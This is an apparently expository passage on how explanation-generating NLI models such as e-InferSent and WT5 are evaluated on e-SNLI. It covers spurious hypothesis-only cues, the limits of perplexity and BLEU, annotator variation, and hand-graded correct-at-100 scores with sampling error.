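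Explanations could also help as part of the worked examples in a prompt, where they can't give away the answer because they explain other pairs. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) tested this with six examples per prompt on four models from 2024, which are well behind the best models of 2026. On e-SNLI, average label accuracy was 59.3% with no examples and 72.4% with six examples that had labels but no explanations. Adding human-written explanations to the examples barely changed accuracy (72.6%), while adding explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini lowered it to 60.8%. Without examples, asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not improve accuracy either (59.1%).

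The explanations in the prompt affected the models' predictions. When Dhaini and colleagues attached each human-written explanation to the wrong example, accuracy on e-SNLI was about 11 points lower than in a comparison setting where the explanations matched their examples.

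## What label accuracy says about explanations

Label accuracy is the share of test pairs for which a model outputs the dataset's label. SNLI has about equal numbers of the three labels, so guessing gives roughly 33%. e-InferSent reached 83.96% on the test set, averaged over five training runs. Label accuracy is easy to compute because it requires no reference explanations or graders, and researchers often use it to choose which version of a model to keep.

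Label accuracy does not measure the quality of the explanation. A model can get many of SNLI's labels right without understanding the sentence pairs, so accurate labels do not show that it can explain how the two sentences relate.

### Labels from the hypothesis alone

The hypothesis "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing" is neutral only in relation to a particular caption. Yet Gururangan and colleagues, whose 2018 result Camburu and colleagues cite, trained a network to predict labels from the hypotheses alone, and it got 67% of them right.

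This is possible because SNLI's workers developed habits in writing hypotheses for each label. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found 3,496 features of the SNLI training set that occur with one label significantly more often than expected by chance. For example, "cat" is associated with contradiction, "outside" and "outdoors" with entailment, and "for" and "to" with neutral. The last two are presumably associated with neutral because they often introduce a purpose, which a photo caption rarely confirms or rules out. The strongest feature is word overlap. When at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the label is disproportionately often entailment. Detecting this overlap requires both sentences but hardly any understanding of them.

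*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) similarly reports that ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained classifier, scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The paper argues that the hypothesis-only score should replace 33% as the baseline. By that standard, e-InferSent is about 17 points above the baseline rather than 51.

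This is a better baseline, but a model that sees both sentences could get its first 67 points by comparing them instead of relying on cues. To check, researchers test models on pairs where the cues don't help. Ross and colleagues fine-tuned BART-Large, a pretrained text generator, on 1,000 SNLI pairs without explanations. It reached 84.6% on the full test set, about the same as e-InferSent, and 73.7% on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled wrongly. BART must have used the premise to do so well on those pairs, though its accuracy was 11 points lower than on the full test set.

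BART did much worse on HANS, a test set that exposes reliance on surface patterns such as word overlap. It scored 50.2%, about what guessing would give on a test with two equally common answers. Camburu and colleagues also cite work by Glockner and colleagues, who made new test pairs by changing SNLI sentences very slightly. Several models with high SNLI accuracy did far worse on the new pairs, even though these were simpler than the originals.

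### Explanations from the hypothesis alone

Camburu and colleagues tested whether a model can also produce correct explanations without the premise. They trained an encoder and decoder like e-InferSent's to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. They tried four decoder sizes and kept the largest, which best predicted the human-written explanations in the validation set. Separately, they trained the same kind of encoder to predict only the label.

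On the first 100 test pairs, the label model got 66 labels right. The explanation model scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete arguments. Camburu and colleagues conclude that, for this architecture, producing correct explanations from spurious correlations is about ten times harder than producing correct labels from them.

The conclusion is plausible because most explanations mention something in the premise. For the swing pair, a hypothesis-only model could guess neutral from the word "mother". It could also write that not every woman is a mother, which would be correct because the premise happens to mention a woman. But for the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the model would have to guess that the adult in the premise is holding a stick.

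However, the factor of ten is too high, because writing an explanation is harder than choosing among three labels, even for a model that sees both sentences. A random guess gets a third of the labels right and practically no explanations. A fairer comparison is with a similar model that also sees the premise. The closest is the explain-then-predict generator without attention, which Camburu and colleagues also trained and selected only for predicting explanations. It explained 49.8% of the correctly labelled pairs correctly. If it labelled about 82 of the 100 pairs correctly, in line with its accuracy on the whole test set, its explanations would score roughly 40 points.

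| | Guessing | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (of 100) | 33 | 66 | about 82 |
| Correct explanations (of 100) | about 0 | 6.83 | about 40 |

Without the premise, the label model keeps about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, and the explanation model keeps about one sixth. The hypothesis alone is therefore about a quarter as useful for explanations as for labels, rather than a tenth. These are rough figures from 100 pairs and two weak generators. A large pretrained model might score higher by guessing what the premise was likely to mention.

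The experiment supports using explanations as a harder test than labels, since a model must use the premise to explain many pairs correctly. But the model may not have used the premise to choose its *label*, because a classifier like e-InferSent's can still rely on a shortcut.

### Transfer to other datasets

The cues in SNLI come from the way its workers wrote, so they may not hold in other datasets. Camburu and colleagues tested e-InferSent without further training on SICK-E, another entailment dataset, and on the more varied MultiNLI. Label accuracy was 53.54% on SICK-E and 57.16% on MultiNLI, compared with 53.27% and 57% for InferSent without explanations. These differences are well within the variation between training runs, so learning to explain did not noticeably improve label accuracy on the other datasets.

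Camburu and colleagues also graded the explanations for the first 100 pairs of each test set. Among correctly labelled pairs, 30.64% of the SICK-E explanations were correct, close to the 34.68% on SNLI. On MultiNLI the share was 1.92%, consistent with one correct explanation among 52 correctly labelled pairs. The wrong explanations on SICK-E were mostly true statements on the right topic, while those on MultiNLI were mostly nonsense or off-topic.

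e-InferSent had higher label accuracy on the dataset where its explanations almost always failed. The explanations probably failed partly because its decoder can write only words that are common in SNLI and was trained only on explanations of photo captions. A classifier can still choose "contradiction" for a sentence about government policy when the decoder can't write about that subject.

Pretrained models later did much better on MultiNLI:

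| System | Trained on MultiNLI labels? | Label accuracy | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-InferSent | No | 57.2% | 1.9% |
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt with pretrained models | No | 56.1% | 47.2% |
| NILE, Independent | No | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| WT5, 11 billion parameters | Yes | 91.5% | 82% |

The second and third rows come from Kumar and Talukdar, who rebuilt the explain-then-predict design from the same pretrained models as NILE. The rebuilt system labels MultiNLI pairs about as accurately as e-InferSent, but a far larger share of its explanations were correct. Some of that gap comes from grading, since Kumar and Talukdar had three non-experts mark each explanation simply correct or incorrect. Counting only explanations that all three accepted, the share was 29.2% for the rebuilt system and 51.6% for NILE. Even 29.2% is many times e-InferSent's share, so pretraining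 probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Label accuracy and the share of correct explanations are only loosely related across Kumar and Talukdar's other variants. A variant whose classifier saw only the two sentences had the highest label accuracy, 79.3%, and 69.1% of its explanations were correct. The Independent version of NILE-PH, which chooses the label from the explanations alone, had a label accuracy of only 55.0%, but 74.6% of its explanations were correct. All these variants use the same explanation generators. Their shares differ because each variant selects its own label, which determines the explanation it gives, and its share counts only the pairs it labels correctly. A variant that labels only the easier pairs correctly can therefore have a higher share of correct explanations without writing better ones.

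Narang and colleagues included MultiNLI's labels in WT5's training data, so its 91.5% label accuracy is an ordinary test score rather than a transfer result. Only the ability to explain had to transfer, and the 82% explanation score suggests that it did. That score is not directly comparable with the others, because raters judged whether an explanation supported the *predicted* label. An explanation of a wrong label could therefore count as correct.

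### Whether learning to explain improves the labels

Explanations contain information that labels lack. In the swing pair, "Woman does not imply mother" identifies the words that matter, whereas a model given only the label "neutral" has to find them itself. Training on explanations might therefore help a model label pairs more accurately.

Training with explanations made practically no difference to InferSent's label accuracy on the full dataset. Camburu and colleagues measured 84.01% without explanations, and e-InferSent reached 83.96%. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with T5-Base, using four designs. Two trained a single model to choose labels and generate explanations, and two passed generated explanations to a second model that chose the label. With a tenth of the SNLI training data, label accuracy was 88.14% without explanations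 and between 87.67% and 88.44% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant. With all the training data, the single-model designs reached 91.14% and 91.20%, compared with 91.01% without explanations.

Hase and colleagues also tried using human explanations purely to raise accuracy, by training models to fill in masked words, and again found no significant gain. Their margins of error were around 0.6 points, so they could have missed a small improvement. They suggest that human explanations are hard for models to learn from because the models may focus on the parts that reveal the label and neglect the rest.

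Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, report a large benefit from explanations that a language model wrote. Their method has three steps:

1. They show PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples and have it write a label and an explanation for each training input.
2. They train a small T5 model on two tasks, with a prefix to indicate which one it should do. After one prefix it outputs the label, and after the other it outputs PaLM's explanation. The loss is L_label + λ L_rationale, where λ sets the weight of the explanations.
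3. At test time they use only the label prefix, so the model doesn't need to generate an explanation, and PaLM is no longer involved.

T5-Base was more accurate when trained on 12.5% of e-SNLI (about 69,000 pairs) with human labels and PaLM's explanations than when trained on the full dataset with human labels alone.

This is hard to reconcile with the null result of Hase and colleagues. One of their designs also used T5-Base, a prefix for each task and a weighted sum of two losses, with human explanations for 10% of the data. It reached 88.44%, while their model without explanations reached 91.01% on the full dataset. The most obvious difference is who wrote the explanations. PaLM's may be more consistent than those of thousands of crowdworkers, and they may pass on knowledge from PaLM's own training. But the two teams also tuned their models differently, and a weaker label-only baseline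 would make explanations look more useful. Separating these causes would require training the same model on both kinds of explanation.

The effect of explanations is also hard to isolate in studies of prompting. In experiments by Dhaini and colleagues, human explanations barely changed e-SNLI accuracy when the examples were picked at random. When the researchers instead picked examples by how faithful the model's own explanations of them were, accuracy with the human explanations rose from 72.6% to between 74.1% and 76.3%. It rose whether they picked the examples the model had explained most faithfully or least faithfully, so the choice of examples may matter more than the explanations attached to them.

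### Whether learning to explain reduces reliance on cues

Explanations could change how a model reaches its labels even if they don't change its accuracy on the SNLI test set. This would be hard to detect with the test set, because cues predict the labels as well there as they do in the training set.

Ross and colleagues looked for such a change in six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs, with and without e-SNLI explanations. Models trained with explanations wrote the label first, then the explanation. As a control, some models were trained on explanations shuffled between pairs. The table shows the results for BART-Large with 1,000 pairs.

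| Test | Accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI test set | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Pairs a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 73.68% | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Pairs whose cues point to a wrong label | 73.82% | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Pairs that people edited to change the label | 71.20% | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18% | +0.44 | +0.86 |

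The gains are small, but most are larger on the difficult pairs than on the full test set. Shuffled explanations lowered accuracy on every test except HANS, so the benefit depends on the content of the explanations, not just on having more text to predict.

With more training data, the benefit tended to disappear or reverse. Every model except BART-Large became worse than its counterpart trained without explanations on at least some of the difficult pairs, and the T5 models were worse on HANS at every training size. Within each family, training with explanations helped larger models more or hurt them less. Ross and colleagues warn that training a model to explain its answers can increase its reliance on spurious cues, which would make it less trustworthy even as it appears more transparent.

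In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) found a much larger benefit with cues they introduced. They reduced e-SNLI to two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and selected 1,000 training pairs so that a cue perfectly predicted the label. For example, the first noun was plural in every entailment pair and in none of the others. In the test set, the cue no longer reliably predicted the label. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on these pairs, either with labels alone or with a human explanation before each label.

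Without a planted cue, the model that explained first was slightly less accurate (89.2%) than the label-only model (91.6%). With a cue, average accuracy fell to 84.4% for the model that explained first and to 71.4% for the label-only model. The protection varied by cue, and the explaining model still lost 13 points when the cue was input length. Ludan and colleagues do not claim that the explanations are faithful and treat them only as an additional training signal.

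The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found benefits with 1,000 training pairs, and in both, larger models benefited more. Ross and colleagues observed harm mainly with larger training sets, which Ludan and colleagues did not use in their main experiments. The studies also differed in the order of outputs, and a model that writes its explanation first can use it to choose the label.

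The type of cue may also matter. A plural noun is unrelated to the reasons annotators give, so learning to write those reasons directs the model away from the cue. SNLI's own cues, however, often appear in the explanations. An annotator who explains why a man playing football contradicts a man sleeping will probably write "sleeping", so training on that explanation could strengthen the link between the word and the label.

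### Disputed labels near the top of the scale

SNLI leaves little room for further gains in accuracy. The best result that Kumar and Talukdar cited in 2020 was 91.9%, and Narang and colleagues reached 92.3% with WT5 in the same year. Narang and colleagues give human accuracy as 89.0%, based on how often individual annotators agreed with the final label. A model trained on half a million examples can learn to predict the annotators' majority vote better than a single annotator does, so WT5's higher score doesn't mean that it understands the sentences better than people do.

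People who haven't learned SNLI's conventions agree with its labels less often. When three of the researchers on Hase's team labelled a sample of SNLI pairs, they matched the dataset 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Hase and colleagues point to similar results from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had people relabel SNLI pairs in 2019 and found that they can remain divided over a pair's label. On such pairs, a model gets credit for predicting the label most of SNLI's workers chose. A one-point difference between two models that both score above 90% may reflect skill at predicting those choices more than any difference in understanding.

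Disputed labels also affect which explanations get credit. Some readers would accept e-InferSent's answer of neutral for the pair about the three hooded men. The dataset's label is entailment, so the model got no credit for its answer, and its explanation could not count as correct either.

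## Perplexity and BLEU: comparing explanations with human-written ones

Perplexity and BLEU both score a model against the human-written reference explanations in e-SNLI. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the words of a reference explanation. BLEU measures how many word sequences the model's own explanation shares with the references. A program can compute either score for the whole test set without human graders, so both would be very useful if they tracked the quality of explanations.

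### Perplexity

Suppose a reference explanation consists of the words w_1 to w_T, and let x be the input. The model goes through the explanation from left to right. At each position it receives x and the human's earlier words, and it gives a probability to the word that comes next. Perplexity combines these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, x))

A model has a perplexity of 1, the best possible value, if it gives every word a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 if it gives every word a probability of 1/10.

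Suppose a model gives the five words of "Woman does not imply mother" the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.004, so the perplexity is 0.004^(−1/5), or about 3.0. On average, the model's uncertainty at each word was equivalent to a choice among about three equally likely words.

Perplexity is the explanation loss that e-InferSent minimises in training, averaged and then exponentiated. Perplexity on the test set therefore measures how well that training carries over to new sentence pairs.

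The model doesn't write an explanation during this calculation, so perplexity can't show whether the explanation it would write is true. Suppose the model in the example gives "not" a probability of only 0.08 and gives "imply" the highest probability after "does". If it wrote its own explanation, it would probably write "Woman does imply mother", which is false. But in the calculation, the model is given the human's "not" before it predicts the next word, so the perplexity rises only from 3.0 to 4.8.

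Such a mistake raises perplexity less in a longer explanation. If the model makes it once in the eleven-word swing explanation, the perplexity increases by a factor of 10^(1/11), or 1.23. The increase is the same for a second model that ranks the right word first everywhere but gives each one about a fifth less probability, even though this model would write a true explanation and the first would write a false one.

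Perplexity can also improve a lot while most explanations are still wrong. The perplexity of the hypothesis-only model fell each time Camburu and colleagues enlarged its decoder, but the largest version still explained only about 7 of 100 pairs correctly. A decoder can presumably lower its perplexity a good deal by learning common sentence patterns, since phrases like "at the same time" are easy to complete without the premise.

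### Why perplexities from different models are hard to compare

Perplexity also depends on the model's vocabulary. Camburu and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than 15 times with a placeholder for unknown words, which left about 12,000 words. The placeholder is easier to predict than the many rare words it stands for, so a smaller vocabulary tends to give a lower perplexity. If every word were replaced with the placeholder, perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value.

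Later models such as T5 split text into subword tokens, so a rare word may take up two or three positions. The model that gives each of the eleven words in the swing explanation a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10 per word. If a tokenizer splits those words into 14 tokens and the probability of the whole sentence stays the same, the perplexity per token is 6.1, although the model is no better at predicting the sentence. A fair comparison would divide each model's total loss by the number of words and also account for the words that one of the models replaced.

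### How BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations. Unlike perplexity, it uses the text that the model actually generates. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each n from 1 to 4, find the precision p_n, the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in a reference. A repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in a reference.
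2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty if the generated text is shorter than the reference. Without it, a model could get a high precision by writing only a few safe words.

With c for the length of the generated text and r for the length of the reference, the formula is

BLEU = min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) × (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^(1/4)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The table applies the formula to four invented explanations of the swing pair, using "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" as the only reference and ignoring capital letters and full stops.

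| Generated explanation | Is it a good explanation? | p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4 | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child does imply daughter and woman does imply mother | No, it is false | 9/9, 6/8, 3/7, 2/6 | 0.80 | 46 |
| Child does not imply dog and woman does not imply cat | No, it is irrelevant | 9/11, 7/10, 5/9, 3/8 | 1 | 59 |
| A woman is not necessarily a mother | Yes | 3/7, 0/6, 0/5, 0/4 | 0.56 | 0 |
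| We cannot tell whether they are related | Yes, though it is not self-contained | 0/7, 0/6, 0/5, 0/4 | 0.56 | 0 |

The first explanation omits both occurrences of "not", which reverses its meaning, but all of its words and most of its two-word sequences are in the reference. The second scores even higher because it copies the reference's sentence pattern and gets only the last word of each half wrong. The third would earn full marks under the e-SNLI grading rules, but it scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference, and a single precision of zero makes the product zero.

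In practice, researchers add up the matches over the whole test set before computing the precisions, so one explanation with no matching phrases doesn't reduce the score to zero. But that explanation still affects the score exactly as gibberish of the same length would, except for any single words it shares with the reference.

In a real near miss, one of the explain-then-predict models was given a premise about three firefighters coming out of a subway station. It wrote that the fact that "firemen are putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave this explanation a score of 0, though they note that it was only one word away from being correct. If a reference had been the same sentence with "coming" instead of the first "putting", the BLEU score would have been about 87.

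### Human explanations score no higher than the weakest model

Camburu and colleagues estimated the BLEU score a person would get by scoring the third human explanation of each test pair against the first two. They then scored the models' explanations against the same two.

| Source of explanations | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| e-InferSent | 10.58 | 22.40 |
| Explain-then-predict without attention | 8.95 | 24.14 |
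| Explain-then-predict with attention | 6.1 | 27.58 |
| Third human explanation | – | 22.51 |

The human explanations score 0.11 BLEU points higher than those of e-InferSent, but e-InferSent's score varied much more than that between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.7). Yet only about a third of e-InferSent's explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct, whereas the human explanations in e-SNLI lost roughly a tenth of the available credit. The best model's explanations score five BLEU points higher than the human ones. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU is "not reliable for our task" and relied on hand grading instead.

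BLEU and perplexity rank the three models in the same order as the hand grading, so the scores are at least somewhat informative. But the models are closely related, with the same vocabulary, type of decoder and training explanations. When the comparison includes people, who write differently, the BLEU ranking is badly wrong.

A model can score higher than people on BLEU just by using more common phrases, even if those phrases are no better. If four in ten annotators would use the phrase "does not imply" for a certain pair, and the other six would each use a different phrase, a model that always writes "does not imply" will match a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators will match each other only about 22% of the time, because they must both use the common phrase (16%) or the same rare one (6%).

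### What the NeurIPS reviewers objected to

The reviewers of the paper by Camburu and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, raised similar problems. They read an earlier version with somewhat different numbers, including a BLEU score of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 35.7% correct explanations.

The first reviewer didn't know how to interpret the BLEU score. A translation with a score of 0.2 would be nonsense, the reviewer wrote, but the generated explanations looked quite good. According to the usual guide for translation, Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, a score between 20 and 29 out of 100 means the gist is clear but there are significant grammatical errors. That would be a strange description of the human-written explanations in e-SNLI, and it would not show that most of e-InferSent's explanations are wrong. The guide is meant for that task,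 where a good translation is expected to resemble the reference much more closely than one e-SNLI explanation resembles another.

The same reviewer asked how anyone could evaluate such systems if human explanations agree so little with each other. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted that human grading was necessary but thought this bottleneck could keep other researchers from adopting the dataset.

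The second reviewer objected to perplexity because the earlier version had no baselines to compare the values with, and because a low perplexity might not mean that the model writes coherent sentences. The reviewer suggested having crowdworkers grade the generated explanations for the full evaluation set. The published paper gives perplexities for three systems, which makes the values easier to interpret, but its hand grading still covers only the first 100 test pairs.

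### BLEU scores from different papers

Even as measures of overlap, BLEU scores are hard to compare between papers because, as Post (2018) points out in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, the name covers a family of calculations. Researchers can choose the number of references, how to compute the length penalty when there are several, and how to treat sequence lengths with no matches. They can also process the text differently before counting, for example by separating punctuation from words or converting it to lowercase.

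Post measured how much some of these choices change the BLEU score of a single translation system's output. Different ways of splitting the text into words changed the score by up to 1.8 points. For English–Finnish translation, adding a second reference raised the score from 22.04 to 25.25. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both the output and the reference raised another English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4, because two placeholders match even when they stand for different words. Camburu and colleagues also replaced rare words in e-SNLI, so if the references they used for scoring contained placeholders, all their BLEU scores would be somewhat inflated.

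*SacreBLEU*, a program that Post released with the paper, processes the references itself and prints a line recording the settings. This helps only if researchers use it consistently. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that many still copied BLEU scores from earlier work without knowing how the text had been processed. Its test showed that changing the processing alone can raise a score by several points.

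### WT5's score of 33.7

Narang and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 33.7 on e-SNLI for the largest version of WT5 and 32.4 for a version with about a fiftieth as many parameters. They listed these alongside the human score of 22.5 and the previous best of 27.6, both from the 2018 paper. They computed their own scores with SacreBLEU, so the numbers may not be fully comparable. A third reference or a different way of splitting text into words could explain part of the largest model's 11-point lead over the human score, but probably not all of it.

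Narang and colleagues think WT5 has learned "some of the spurious characteristics" of the reference explanations, and they don't conclude that it explains better than people do. The clearest support comes from CoS-E, another dataset they used, which explains answers to commonsense questions. Many of its reference explanations are useless. One question asks what you fill with ink to print, and the explanation for the answer "printer" reads "health complications". When the researchers tried to write good explanations of their own for CoS-E, they got a BLEU score of 0.51 against these references, while the largest WT5 model, which was trained on CoS-E's explanations, scored 5.17.

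Some of WT5's lead on e-SNLI may reflect the quality of its explanations. Crowdworkers judged that 90% of its explanations supported the label, compared with 78% of the reference explanations. BLEU alone couldn't have shown this, because a model can also raise its score by imitating annotators' habits.

### Why valid explanations differ

Abzianidze suggests that BLEU works better for translation because the source sentence limits what a correct translation can contain. An inference problem limits its explanation much less. In the swing pair, one annotator might write that the woman could be an aunt, another that the child could be a boy, and a third that standing behind a child is not the same as playing with her. All three are valid reasons for the neutral label, but they share few words.

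Explanations also vary in length. Abzianidze found that the longest explanation of an e-SNLI validation pair averages 18.3 tokens and the shortest 9.1. If an explanation of 18.3 tokens is the only reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 9.1-token explanation by exp(1 − 18.3/9.1), or 0.36. The shorter explanation could then score no more than 36 out of 100, even if every word sequence in it also occurred in the reference.

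Studies of how people label inference pairs show why explanations differ in content. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 pairs from MultiNLI. Unlike the e-SNLI annotators, those for LiveNLI chose the labels themselves and then explained their choices.

In one pair, the premise is a speaker's complaint about being sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction for different reasons:

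- One pointed out that the speaker is talking about winter, not summer. This annotator assumed that both sentences refer to the same season.
- The other reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. This argument doesn't need that assumption.

A third annotator chose neutral because the same person could also complain about the summer heat. Jiang and colleagues found very different explanations for the same label in about 13% of the pairs. They counted explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

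Some of the variation could be error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. Annotators approved 88.57% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other three approved 82.82%. Most explanations therefore made sense to the other annotators, even though the pairs came from a collection where people often disagree about the label.

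One of their pairs shows how little two accepted explanations can overlap. The premise is about people who made little effort to convert locals or expand their territory, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped with both. One annotator explained the contradiction with "They did not try to expand their territory." Another wrote "They made little effort to convert the locals or to expand their territory" and added "So they did not help." The other annotators accepted both explanations. With the longer explanation as the reference, the four precisions for the shorter one are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and their geometric mean is 0.5. Multiplying this by the brevity penalty of 0.29 gives a BLEU score of 14 out of 100.

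Weber-Genzel and colleagues also found clear errors. For the same pair, one person had chosen entailment and given an explanation about a speaker who does not understand. All four annotators, including the person who wrote it, rejected it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these repeated judgements to estimate how difficult each pair is and how annotators consistently differ. If part of the variation reflects stable differences between people, collecting explanations more carefully won't remove that part.

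### Kinds of reason in e-SNLI

The pairs in LiveNLI and VariErr come from MultiNLI. For e-SNLI, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LiTEx*, sorted the human explanations of 1,002 pairs into eight categories by the kind of reason they give. Six categories cover reasons based on the text, such as a relation between word meanings, a logical conflict, or something the premise does not mention. The other two cover reasons based on world knowledge, either everyday facts or social norms and typical causes. Two annotators who categorised a separate set of 201 explanations agreed closely (0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

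For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Explanations of the same pair were less similar, on BLEU and other measures, when they covered more categories. In one example, two people highlighted the words "sweatshirt" and "tank top" but gave different reasons. One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska.

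The 61.2% figure is much higher than the 13% in LiveNLI, mainly because the two studies use different criteria for when explanations differ. Hong and colleagues put "Tall and short are not the same" under word meaning and "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" under logical conflict. Many readers would consider these the same reason in different words. So the share of e-SNLI pairs with substantially different reasons is probably well below 61%, but BLEU would be low for the tall and short explanations too. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) has since applied the categories to two more inference datasets and used them to compare the reasons people give when they choose different labels.

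Human variation also limits how low perplexity can go. If half of the annotators would begin an explanation with "Child" and the other half with "Woman", the best a model can do is give each word a probability of 1/2. This raises its perplexity even if it has learned both reasons perfectly. Some of the perplexity in e-SNLI must come from choices like this, and training cannot remove it.

Luo and colleagues argue that if human explanations differ greatly, one cannot expect a model trained on them to do any better. On BLEU, however, the attention model and WT5 both scored higher against the references than a third annotator did. The argument still holds for which reason a model gives, because there is no single right one to learn.

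### Large language models and the e-SNLI style

Models that have not learned the annotators' style get very low BLEU scores. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B the sentence pair and the correct label and asked for several explanations. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average BLEU scores were between 4 and 5, far below e-InferSent's 22.40. Much of this gap arises because Hong and colleagues scored each explanation against the single reference that matched it best and then averaged the results, while the 2018 scores use two references together. The low scores are poor evidence that these models explain worse than e-InferSent, a 2018 network whose explanations were mostly wrong.

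Giving the models the list of eight categories raised their scores to between 6 and 8 with the better of two prompt formats for each model. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the categories bring the models closer to human reasoning. However, the prompt also contained an example for each category, which the basic prompt did not, so some of the improvement may come from imitating the wording of the examples.

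BLEU has also failed on a related task, where people explain why a sentence makes no sense. Abzianidze cites a 2020 study by Wang and colleagues in which BLEU scores for such explanations did not correlate well with human judgements.

### What the scores are still good for

Perplexity works well for choosing between versions of the same model, such as decoders of different sizes, because the vocabulary and the reference explanations stay the same. It is also a way to detect overfitting with little compute, because validation perplexity starts to rise when a model memorises its training explanations.

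BLEU can show whether a model's output still resembles the explanations it was trained on. A sudden drop after a change to the training data or the decoding method is worth investigating, even though the new explanations may be just as good. Narang and colleagues used BLEU this way when they reduced the number of training explanations. The settings have to stay the same throughout, and small differences mean little without repeated runs, because the scores of the 2018 models varied by about half a point or more between runs.

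Neither score is suitable for comparing models that write in different styles, or a model with people. BLEU also does not track simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. Researchers have proposed replacing BLEU with METEOR, BERTScore or language models as judges, but Camburu and colleagues went back to reading the explanations.

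## Correct-at-100: grading explanations by hand

After rejecting BLEU, Camburu and colleagues judged their models by reading the explanations one at a time. Their score, correct-at-100, takes four steps:

1. Take the first 100 pairs of the SNLI test set.
2. Keep the pairs that the model labelled correctly.
3. Grade each remaining explanation from 0 to 1, giving k/n to one that makes k of the n required arguments.
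4. Average the grades.

e-InferSent labelled 80 of the 100 pairs correctly and scored 34.68%, so its explanations earned about 27.75 of 80 possible points. The other 20 pairs drop out because an argument for the wrong label can't be correct. The explain-then-predict models scored 49.8% without attention and 64.27% with it. By the same grading rules, the human-written explanations in e-SNLI earned about 90% of the available credit.

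### Three graded explanations

Camburu and colleagues published nine of their models' explanations with the grades they gave. Three of them show how the rules work in practice.

| Premise and hypothesis | Label | Explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three young men in hoods stand in a street facing the camera / Three people in hoods pose for a picture | Entailment | Three young men are people | 0.33 |
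| Three firefighters come out of a subway station / They are putting out a fire inside it | Neutral | The firefighters may not be putting out a fire inside the station | 1 |
| A doctor and her assistant look through medical manuals / A man is eating a sandwich | Contradiction | A man is not a woman | 1 |

The explanation about the young men makes one of the three arguments the graders required, which Camburu and colleagues call arguably the easiest. It doesn't explain why standing in front of a camera amounts to posing, which is presumably the hard part of the pair. Someone grading with only a yes or no might accept the explanation because it is true, or reject it because it leaves out the hard part.

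The other two grades are generous. The explanation about the firefighters adds little beyond the point that the hypothesis may be false, and it leaves out that they are coming out of the station. When Camburu and colleagues checked the human-written explanations, they gave no credit to uninformative ones, so a stricter grader could have given this one 0. "A man is not a woman" works for the doctor, since "her assistant" in the premise shows that the doctor is a woman, but the assistant could be a man. Another model's explanation for the same pair, that nobody can look and eat at the same time, got 0.

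### Sampling error

A score from 80 explanations is only a rough estimate of the score on the whole test set. If every grade were 0 or 1, the standard error would follow from the binomial formula:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3468 × 0.6532/80) ≈ 0.053

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 10 points, so e-InferSent's score on the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 45%.

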